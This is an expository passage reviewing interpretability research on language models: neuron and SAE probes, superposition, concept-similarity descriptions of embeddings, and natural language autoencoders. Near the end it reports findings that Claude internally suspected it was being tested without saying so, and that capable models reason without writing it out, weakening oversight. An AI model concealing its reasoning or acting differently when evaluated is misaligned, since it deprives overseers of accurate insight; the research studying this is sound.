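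The neurons that were easiest to interpret were in the middle layers and responded to the kind of text. One had high values for French, and another responded to the word *return* only in programs written in Go. Setting the French neuron of the smallest model to zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8%, with almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be an excellent detector and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

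Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers detected particular two-word phrases almost perfectly on the test data, but responded to many unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. Three neurons each responded to "social security" and much else, but the sum of their values identified the phrase almost perfectly.

Larger models used fewer neurons for some properties, such as programming languages, and about as many for others, such as parts of speech. For some properties, single neurons may become worse detectors as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in programs, and shouting.

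The choice of test data can make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect.) But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest were section headings. The test data was random text, which contains so few headings that they hardly affected the score. Similarly, neurons that seemed to recognise athletes in a particular sport mostly responded to anything about that sport. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

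### SAE features against raw activations

If the network's own axes are hard to read, a probe can use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if these features match the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. They tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the model's raw vectors.

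They simulated a practitioner who trains several probes, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average result. Including them also didn't help on average when data was scarce (down to two examples) or when one class was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, an ordinary linear probe on the raw vectors did better than the SAE probe.

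The SAE probes also tended to do worse when the text changed. One feature detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than probes on the raw vectors. They took each feature's highest value over all the words of a text, and did the same with each raw coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this is unfair to the raw vectors, because a coordinate's maximum means little if its axis is arbitrary. When their SAE probes pooled features in this way and the raw probes used only the last word, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% once the raw probes could combine words by attention, which doesn't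 depend on the axes.

The features did make problems in the data easy to notice. A punctuation feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect wrong labels in a well-known grammar test, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. An ordinary linear probe also led to both discoveries, but it gives only one direction per task, while an SAE gives many labelled features to inspect.

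Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly, and suggest testing on models whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) runs a similar test on artificial data. Linear probes trained on the raw vectors detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had labels for every feature and the SAE had none, but the result still shows that the raw vectors contained information that the SAE failed to separate.

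Newer SAEs haven't closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a clear improvement on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only a marginal one on the 113 tasks. Whether the SAE or the raw values do better also depends on the model and the property being probed. When *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) probed for properties of languages, the SAE did better than the raw values in the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B but worse in later ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the raw values were better for syntax and the SAE for the sounds of a language.

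According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes on raw vectors fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, if the training data combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, a probe may fail on texts that combine 1 and 3.

A less accurate probe can be worth using if it is easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on SAE features and on the residual stream. The SAE probe was less accurate, but it put nearly all its weight on a few features, while the residual stream probe spread its weight over thousands of coordinates. The concentrated weight made it easier to find neurons to correct.

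Feed-forward neurons may offer some of the same readability without a second network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran the 113 tasks on the features of SAE-like transcoders and on neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

Researchers have also compared the two approaches at steering, or changing a model's output by editing its internal values. On the *AxBench* (2025) benchmark, simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poorly chosen features partly caused this result. With better selection and labelling, their SAE features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adding small matrices to its weights. But their selection process is supervised, so it loses the SAE's advantage of finding concepts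 without labels.

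## When concepts do not fit one to a dimension

Naming a neuron, rotating an axis towards a group of words and training a dimension on a thesaurus category all assume that one dimension can represent one concept. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a 768-dimensional text embedding can give perpendicular axes to at most 768 concepts, far fewer than the 3,467 categories in the third level of Wikipedia's category graph alone.

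Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The chance that its absolute value exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs over the limit is below $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this bound is at most 1, some choice of $N$ directions has no such pair. This is true for any $N$ up to $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, so at least that many directions fit.

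| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle between two directions | Directions that fit in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 768 |
| 0.20 | 78° | at least 2,100 |
| 0.25 | 76° | at least 160,000 |
| 0.30 | 73° | at least 31 million |

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed numbers in the last three rows.

### Superposition

Many researchers think that language models store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions as the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the other two. If only A is present, the dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, their sum is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength.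 If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. If features have random directions in 768 dimensions, 20 other features of strength 1 typically change a feature's reading by about 0.16, which is tolerable, but 200 change it by about 0.51.

No rotation can give A, B and C an axis each. In 768 dimensions, a rotation can align its axes with at most 768 features, and only if those features are already perpendicular. A feature in a random direction has small values on every axis, the largest typically about 0.12, so nobody would find it by reading the top words of each axis. Oblique rotation allows axes that are not perpendicular, but neither it nor independent component analysis returns more axes than the embedding has dimensions.

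Probes of single dimensions have a related problem, because a dimension that looks muddled may be one part of a clear feature. In the example, B and C have the same value on the first axis, so a probe on that coordinate alone can't distinguish them, but a probe on both coordinates can. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons for "social security" that each responded to many other things, but their sum identified the phrase.

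An overcomplete dictionary, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can list all three directions, which can help with finding rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Pairs of SAE features revealed the combinations, but a language model that read the texts could miss them when the order changed.

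But with more directions than dimensions, one vector has many descriptions. A, B and C add up to zero, so adding 1 to all three strengths changes nothing, and only the preference for few active features favours one description over another. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, restate a 2005 theorem on when that preference is enough. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, a description with $K$ active features is the only one that short, provided that

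$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

With a $\mu$ of 0.25, the guarantee covers only two active features. For 20 active features, $\mu$ must be below 0.026. That is impossible for a dictionary of 65,536 directions in 768 dimensions, because the Welch bound implies that some pair of them has a cosine of at least 0.036. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE may still find the right features without it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the lack of a guarantee contributes to the differences between SAEs trained from different random starts.

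### Are neurons really that mixed?

Some recent work argues that researchers have attributed too much to superposition. The standard examples of mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the mixed neurons in the model's late layers came mostly from flaws in its architecture and from weak interpretability tools. Ordinary architectural improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata presents the wider claim, that networks are generally legible, as a working hypothesis.

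In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron in a language model and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word *John* when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts, but its contribution is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

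This helps with interpreting neurons, but not with interpreting the coordinates of an embedding. The Llama model has about 459,000 such neurons, all writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their contributions can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a single clear function. Text embeddings usually come from this stream, so one of their coordinates can still mix many concepts.

### Making features almost perpendicular

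Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap itself by retraining an SAE and then the language model around it. To the SAE's reconstruction error they added the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (f_i \cdot f_j)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The SAE had 65,536 features, with 20 active per token. Checking every pair would have taken too much computation, so each training step applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features. They then fixed the directions, inserted the SAE after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model on maths problems. Everything that the later layers received now passed through the SAE.

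Less overlap should make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. If someone raises feature $l$ by $\alpha$, the vector's dot product with feature $j$ changes by $\alpha(f_j \cdot f_l)$. When $\alpha$ is 200, a cosine of 0.1 between the two features causes an unwanted change of 20, and a cosine of 0.01 causes a change of 2.

To test this, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's first names and took 30 maths problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem became active, they set it to zero and set the feature for another name to 200. Trying every combination of names gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 60.1% of the time without the penalty and 70.9% of the time with the strongest penalty used in this test. The old name almost never remained under either condition, and accuracy on the maths didn't differ significantly between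 them.

In another example, they replaced the feature for *Jerry* with one that a language model had labelled as aquarium capacity or fish populations. The model's answer then described a man called Aquaman, and the arithmetic was the same and still correct. The texts that activated the feature included *aquafaba* as well as *aquarium*, so the feature probably stood for the letters "aqua", and the label was too narrow.

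The penalty didn't make individual features easier to interpret. When a language model had to match each feature's description to one of five passages, it was right about 40% of the time with or without the penalty, compared with 20% for guessing. The penalty made the descriptions significantly less similar to each other, but the effect was small, with their average cosine similarity staying close to 0.59.

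More features also went unused as the penalty grew. With a penalty ten times as strong as in the name test, the SAE used less than half as many features as it did with no penalty. When Miller and colleagues tried the method on Wikipedia text, the model predicted words about as well as a model fine-tuned without an SAE, but the text it wrote was often factually wrong. They blame the fine-tuning set-up and suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the SAE has features. The model without an SAE didn't have this problem, so inserting one may be the cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Because the language model itself changed, its new features don't show how the original Gemma stored the same concepts.

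### Describing a vector by its similarity to named concepts

Simhi and Markovitch avoid the search for axes altogether. Their method, Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES), uses the same model to embed the names of many concepts, then describes any vector by its similarity to each of them. If $f$ is the embedding model and $\tau(c_i)$ is the name of concept $c_i$, the concept's vector is $\hat c_i = f(\tau(c_i))$. The description of a vector $l$ is

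$$\mathrm{CES}(l) = \big(\mathrm{sim}(l, \hat c_1),\; \dots,\; \mathrm{sim}(l, \hat c_n)\big).$$

If all vectors have length 1 and the similarity is the cosine, this is a matrix multiplication,

$$\mathrm{CES}(l) = M l,$$

where the rows of $M$ are the concept vectors. For example, suppose *animals* has the vector (0.6, 0.8), *farming* (0, 1) and *sport* (0.8, −0.6). A text with the vector (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.96 for animals, 0.6 for farming and 0.28 for sport. Two dimensions are enough for three named scores, because nothing requires the concepts to be perpendicular.

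The arbitrary choice of axes also no longer matters, because a rotation moves the text and the concept names together and leaves all the cosines the same. The method needs only a way to get vectors for texts, without training or access to the model's internals. The list of concepts determines how much of the original vector is preserved. With 37 concepts, $M$ preserves at most 37 of the 768 dimensions, while 768 or more concepts could preserve them all if their vectors point in enough different directions.

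The names come from Wikipedia's category graph. Describing everything in fine detail would take a very long list, so Simhi and Markovitch add detail only where the texts at hand need it:

1. Start with the 37 broadest categories.
2. Describe each text in a sample with the current categories and average the descriptions.
3. Take the category with the highest average and add its best subcategories, judged by a score based on how similar they are to their siblings.
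4. Repeat until the list reaches the chosen size.

The broader category can stay in the list or be dropped, and keeping it often helped. The printed algorithm allows the same category to be chosen again, which could stop the list from growing. If the texts have class labels, the choice of which category to split also depends on how mixed the classes are among the texts for which a category ranks highest. A category that ranks highest for texts from several classes is a good candidate for splitting.

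Simhi and Markovitch applied this to SRoBERTa, a sentence-embedding model. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the three highest-scoring concepts were *viruses*, *disease outbreaks* and *virus taxonomy*.

### How well the descriptions match the model

Simhi and Markovitch trained one classifier on SRoBERTa's vectors and another on the 768-concept descriptions to test whether the new coordinates keep the information in the old ones. They measured how often the two classifiers agreed. This is stricter than comparing accuracies, because two classifiers can each be right on 80% of texts but agree on only 60%.

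| Dataset | Agreement with random guessing | Agreement, random forests | Agreement, nearest neighbours | Forest accuracy, original vectors (%) | Forest accuracy, concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Yahoo | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 61.5 | 57.9 |
| Ohsumed (medicine) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
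| AG News | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| R8 (news) | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| BBC News | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 97.0 | 95.8 |

Agreement was higher for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares whole vectors by cosine. A random forest splits texts on one coordinate at a time, so its results depend on the axes, and two forests might disagree even if one was trained on just a rotated copy of the other's vectors. Simhi and Markovitch don't report how often forests agree on such copies, which would show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the axes alone.

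Random names would pass this test perfectly, so Simhi and Markovitch also used the rating test described earlier, in which people choose between two classes after seeing only a text's three highest concepts. They compared the majority choice of three graduate students with the choices of a random forest and of a simpler classifier that picks the class with the nearest average vector.

| Dataset | Texts | Agreement with random forest | Agreement with nearest class average |
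|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BBC News | 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ohsumed | 17 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Yahoo | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give 0.5 on average, but with 20 texts it reaches 0.65 or more about 13% of the time, so the Yahoo result for the forest is weak evidence by itself. Over all four datasets, people agreed with the forest on about 57 of 77 texts, which is very unlikely to be luck. However, the refinement had made their task easier by adapting the concepts to each dataset, as had a selection step that kept only a fifth of the concepts before the students saw the top three. A description made without a particular task in mind would probably be harder to use.

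With language models as raters, naming each original dimension after a common word gave only about 55% agreement. Naming the dimensions after Wikipedia categories did no better (53% and 54% in two versions), while CES reached 75%. CES lost only two of the 24 comparisons, both on AG News.

This supports the view that SRoBERTa's raw dimensions don't each hold a concept that a short name could capture, but it doesn't show that CES beats every method based on axes. Naming a dimension by its single top word is crude, and Simhi and Markovitch didn't rotate the axes first, a step that makes them easier to read in other embeddings.

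### Where similarity to names misleads

Similar concepts overlap. The top three concepts for the virus sentence mean almost the same thing, so a reader learns less from them than from three unrelated concepts. In the made-up example, *animals* and *farming* have a cosine of 0.8, so a text that points exactly along *animals* scores 0.8 for *farming* even if it never mentions a farm. Because of this overlap, the scores are not parts that add up to the vector. POLAR, the method with antonym scales, does give such parts, but each one depends on which other scales are in the set, while a CES score doesn't depend on the other concepts in the list.

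The list also limits what the description can contain. Simhi and Markovitch tested only on topic classification because their categories lack the concepts needed for sentiment. An angry review and a happy review of the same restaurant could get nearly the same top concepts, even if SRoBERTa represents the difference clearly. Every text also gets three top concepts, even when none of them fits well.

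Another weakness is that the method relies on the model to embed the category names sensibly. For "Manhattan Project", SRoBERTa's top concepts were *military projects*, *New York City nightlife* and *space programs*. The nightlife category may rank high because the model's vector for the phrase partly reflects Manhattan the place, or because the model embeds the category name poorly, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

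Comparing phrases directly can help check these results. For "FC Barcelona", the top concepts from another model, SBERT, were *government of Spain*, *Spanish people* and *Catalan culture*, which suggests that its vector did not capture the link to football. That vector was closer to "politics in Spain" (similarity 0.57) than to "Miami Dolphins" (0.42), while SRoBERTa's was closer to the sports team (0.40 against 0.30). This confirms the specific finding, but the check uses the same kind of similarity as the method and so has the same limitations.

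### Translating vectors into text

A fixed list of names can't express a thought that combines concepts in a new way. SAEs have the same limit, since they describe a vector as a sum of features from a dictionary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, has it too. It reads out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers with one linear map per layer, computed by averaging estimates of how small changes in a vector affect the model's later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the map by grouping similar vectors, estimating the effects separately for each group, and mostly discarding groups that give poor readings.

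Other methods train a language model to describe vectors in whole sentences. Many of them learn from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said, so researchers can train them only where they already know what the vector should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this restriction. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, turns a vector $h$ into a text $z$. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

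$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

This is an autoencoder whose middle layer is a passage of English. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The texts explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors after the training on summaries and 60% to 80% after the main training. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the figure only slightly, so the two parts weren't relying on a hidden code.

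The explanations can help researchers find the cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This helped researchers find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

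Editing an explanation can also change the model's behaviour. While Claude was writing a couplet, the explanation mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, rebuilt the vector from the edited text, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

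The explanations also contain many false statements. For example, one might name a particular king when the input mentions only his dynasty. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more reliable than those that appeared once.

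These checks cover claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to verify, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that they are true. The reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so it would probably rebuild the vector well from a text that repeated the input without interpreting the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect evidence to check one such claim, that Claude suspects it is being tested. The suspicion appeared in the explanations more often during safety tests than during ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This was true even when Claude's written answers hardly ever mentioned the suspicion.

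In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, whereas it used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms. One reason is a worry that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
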